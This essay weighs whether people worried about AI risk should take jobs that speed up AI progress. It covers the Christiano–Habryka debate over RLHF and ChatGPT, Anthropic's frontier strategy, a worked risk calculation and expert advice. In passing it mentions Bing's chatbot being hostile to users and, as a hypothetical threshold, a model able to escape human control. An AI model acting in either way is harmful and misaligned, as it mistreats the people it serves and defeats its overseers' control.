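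In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he responded to people who thought this work had sped up dangerous AI. He argued that companies could have got similar results by training models to imitate good examples, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more profitable. In a footnote added later, he made what he called wild guesses that his work at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI the most, but not the top ten, and that it brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

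Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, strongly disagreed. ChatGPT had just started a race between Google and Microsoft, and he thought RLHF was almost its only difference from the much less popular GPT-3. He compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. He was also not convinced that others would soon have done the same, since the only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success more to its convenient chat window and to the public not having noticed how good the models already were.

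Two comparisons give some evidence of what RLHF added. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people had rated highly, then used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that showed a real but modest improvement, although OpenAI may also have changed the underlying training data. Habryka pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for its hostility to users and apparently had not been trained with RLHF. But the claim that it lacked RLHF was an outsider's guess, and Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. RLHF plausibly made models only slightly better at most tasks but much less likely to embarrass a company, which matters a lot when the company is deciding whether to sell them.

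Habryka and Christiano ended up closer to agreement than they had started. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion was only 2–5% of it. Christiano then estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI one to four weeks closer. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected much of the new money to go directly into building AGI. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the effect of RLHF alone would be smaller.

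Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but developing RLHF sooner also brings the harm forward, so he has to count both the benefits and the harm as effects of his work, even if someone else would have developed it later. If his work made RLHF available two years early, it gave safety researchers two extra years to study its failures and companies two extra years to sell products that used it.

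### What Anthropic said about the frontier, and what it did

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says they thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps starting within a decade, and weren't confident it would go well. They wanted to study models close to the best available. A commenter in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* said an employee had described the plan as staying close to the leading developers, so that the research was relevant, but not taking the lead, to avoid speeding up the race.

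At first Anthropic did hold back. It had a version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but didn't release it until March 2023. The delay was probably expensive, since by one estimate ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users that January.

People disagree about whether Anthropic had promised to keep holding back. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen says a conversation in October 2022 left him with a similar impression, at least about what the company would release. But one employee says that before joining, they understood the strategy as thinking carefully about each release, not as a promise to avoid advancing the state of the art. Carlsmith thinks the company's reluctance was genuine but eventually gave way, which he considers different from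 breaking a promise. Either way, people who supported Anthropic because they expected it to stay behind could not make it do so.

Anthropic didn't stay behind its competitors. Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-4 in some respects, and METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed in the year to late 2026, even though its CEO, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slower pace. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, said that AI was contributing to its own improvement faster than the company had expected.

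Anthropic's history suggests that a company can't easily plan to stay just behind the frontier, because it needs customers to pay for its models and many of them want the best one available. This doesn't prove that founding Anthropic was a mistake. Without Anthropic, many of its researchers might have stayed at OpenAI and made OpenAI's models better. METR might also have had no developer willing to give it almost as much access as an employee has.

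### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher is considering a job at a careful developer, where she would work on both safety and capabilities. Her capabilities work would cause AI to reach a dangerous threshold, such as a model that can escape human control, 5 days sooner. But if she turned the job down, the person hired instead would have 80% of that effect, so she is responsible for only 1 day. If each lost month of preparation adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, losing that day adds about 0.0067 percentage points.

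Her safety work reduces the risk from the developer's models by 0.02 points more than the substitute's work would. This helps only if the developer reaches the threshold first, which has a 40% chance, so the expected gain is 0.008 points. The overall effect is

$$l \times b - (1 - s) \times d \times r$$

where *l* is the developer's chance of leading, *b* is the benefit of her safety work, *s* is the share of the acceleration that a substitute would have caused, *d* is the number of days, and *r* is the risk that each lost day adds. The result is a reduction in risk of about 0.0013 points, so she should take the job. But if the substitute would have produced only 70% of the acceleration, she is responsible for 1.5 days, which cost 0.01 points. Taking the job would then increase the risk by 0.002 points.

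Small changes to the other numbers can also reverse the answer. The table shows how much each one can change before the job does more harm than good, if everything else stays the same.

| Quantity | Assumed value | The job does harm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share a substitute would have caused | 80% | below 76% |
| Days closer, before substitution | 5 | above 6 |
| Risk added by each lost month | 0.2 points | above 0.24 points |
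| Benefit of her safety work | 0.02 points | below about 0.017 points |
| Developer's chance of leading | 40% | below about 33% |

Christiano and Habryka both knew the subject well, yet they disagreed far more than this about the effect of a single product. So a candidate can use this sort of calculation to work out which questions to ask, but not to decide whether to take the job.

### What is known about each number

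Five days is probably too high for an ordinary hire. One respondent in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add 1/6,000 to the field. If everyone contributed equally, a year of that researcher's work would bring AGI about an hour and a half closer. Another respondent objected that a few top researchers account for a large share of progress. But even Christiano, who placed himself in the top 100, guessed at a speedup of only a few days from several years' work. The figure could be higher for a researcher who now directs many AI agents.

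80,000 Hours thinks substitution is usually too hard to model. It also doubts that candidates are easy to replace, because a company offers the job to the person it expects to do best, and because high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent. A study of 34,000 unexpected worker deaths in Germany, by the economists Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining, partly supports this doubt. After a death, employers on average raised the pay of the remaining staff. They raised it more, and hired fewer outsiders, where few people were available in the dead worker's occupation. Frontier AI researchers are also scarce, so the assumed 80% may be too high, though German workplaces are a distant comparison.

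How much a lost month matters depends on when it is lost. Christiano thought a week in 2018 mattered little because few people were doing much to reduce the risk. Thousands more people are working on it in 2026, including evaluators inside companies and legislators drafting bills, so a week probably matters more now. His defence of RLHF is therefore more convincing for work done then than for similar work today.

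The benefits are just as uncertain. If five developers had an equal chance of leading, *l* would be 20%, and the researcher in the example would increase the risk. But if she published her safety work and the other four used it, the benefit could be much larger than in the example.

### What experts advise

80,000 Hours asked 22 people in 2022 whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should take a job that advances AI capabilities. It considered all of them well informed, and eleven replied. Three were mostly against it, and one more advised scepticism by default. Four thought the acceleration usually mattered little or could be outweighed, and the other three said it depended heavily on the work. The nonprofit chose people with a range of views, so these numbers don't measure what most experts think.

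Their reasons are more informative. One would support a junior person taking such a job to learn, if she kept friends who worry about AI risk. He or she would support taking a job to influence the company only if the position was very senior. Another cared most about good faith between the leading companies. By that standard, even capabilities work could be worthwhile if it made one company noticeably less afraid that another would betray it. Several warned that people tend to adopt their colleagues' views.

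The guide's rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up AI progress, with some exceptions. 80,000 Hours thinks most jobs at frontier developers fit this description, including marketing, fundraising and communications, and recommends them only to someone who trusts the company a great deal. It is more positive about alignment research and about protecting models from theft, which it guesses is useful even at an irresponsible company. The nonprofit discloses a possible conflict of interest: Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president. This is more reason to question its judgements of particular companies than its distinction between types of job.

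### Could acceleration be harmless, or even good?

Someone who doesn't expect AI to cause a catastrophe can set *r* to zero, which removes the objection. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long dismissed the more extreme fears about AI. Others, including the investor Marc Andreessen in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto," argue that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

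This is a serious argument, and the example's numbers can roughly test it. About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, which is extremely optimistic, each day of delay would mean 170,000 more deaths. But if each lost day of preparation adds 0.0067 percentage points to the chance that AI kills everyone, it adds about 550,000 deaths on average, so delay is still better. The two are equal when a lost month adds about 0.06 points. Someone who counts only people alive today, is equally optimistic about the benefits, and thinks a month of preparation reduces the risk by less than that should prefer speed. Carlsmith thinks even a purely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years.

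Some people who fear a catastrophe think acceleration can help. If developers hold back while chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, someone could later use them all at once and make very sudden progress. Christiano would rather see the most important training runs cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a developer that is already spending heavily can't scale up as suddenly. One of the surveyed experts added that if AGI arrives sooner, fewer companies may be able to build it. OpenAI has argued that releasing models as they improve gives society time to adapt.

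Chipmakers build more factories when AI companies buy more chips, so slower development would also mean fewer chips, which weakens the first of these arguments. 80,000 Hours points out that Sam Altman undermined OpenAI's version of the argument by pursuing large projects to expand the supply of computing power. The argument also made more sense when developers were spending little. By late 2026 they were committing hundreds of billions of dollars, so speeding them up further would do much less to prevent a sudden jump later.
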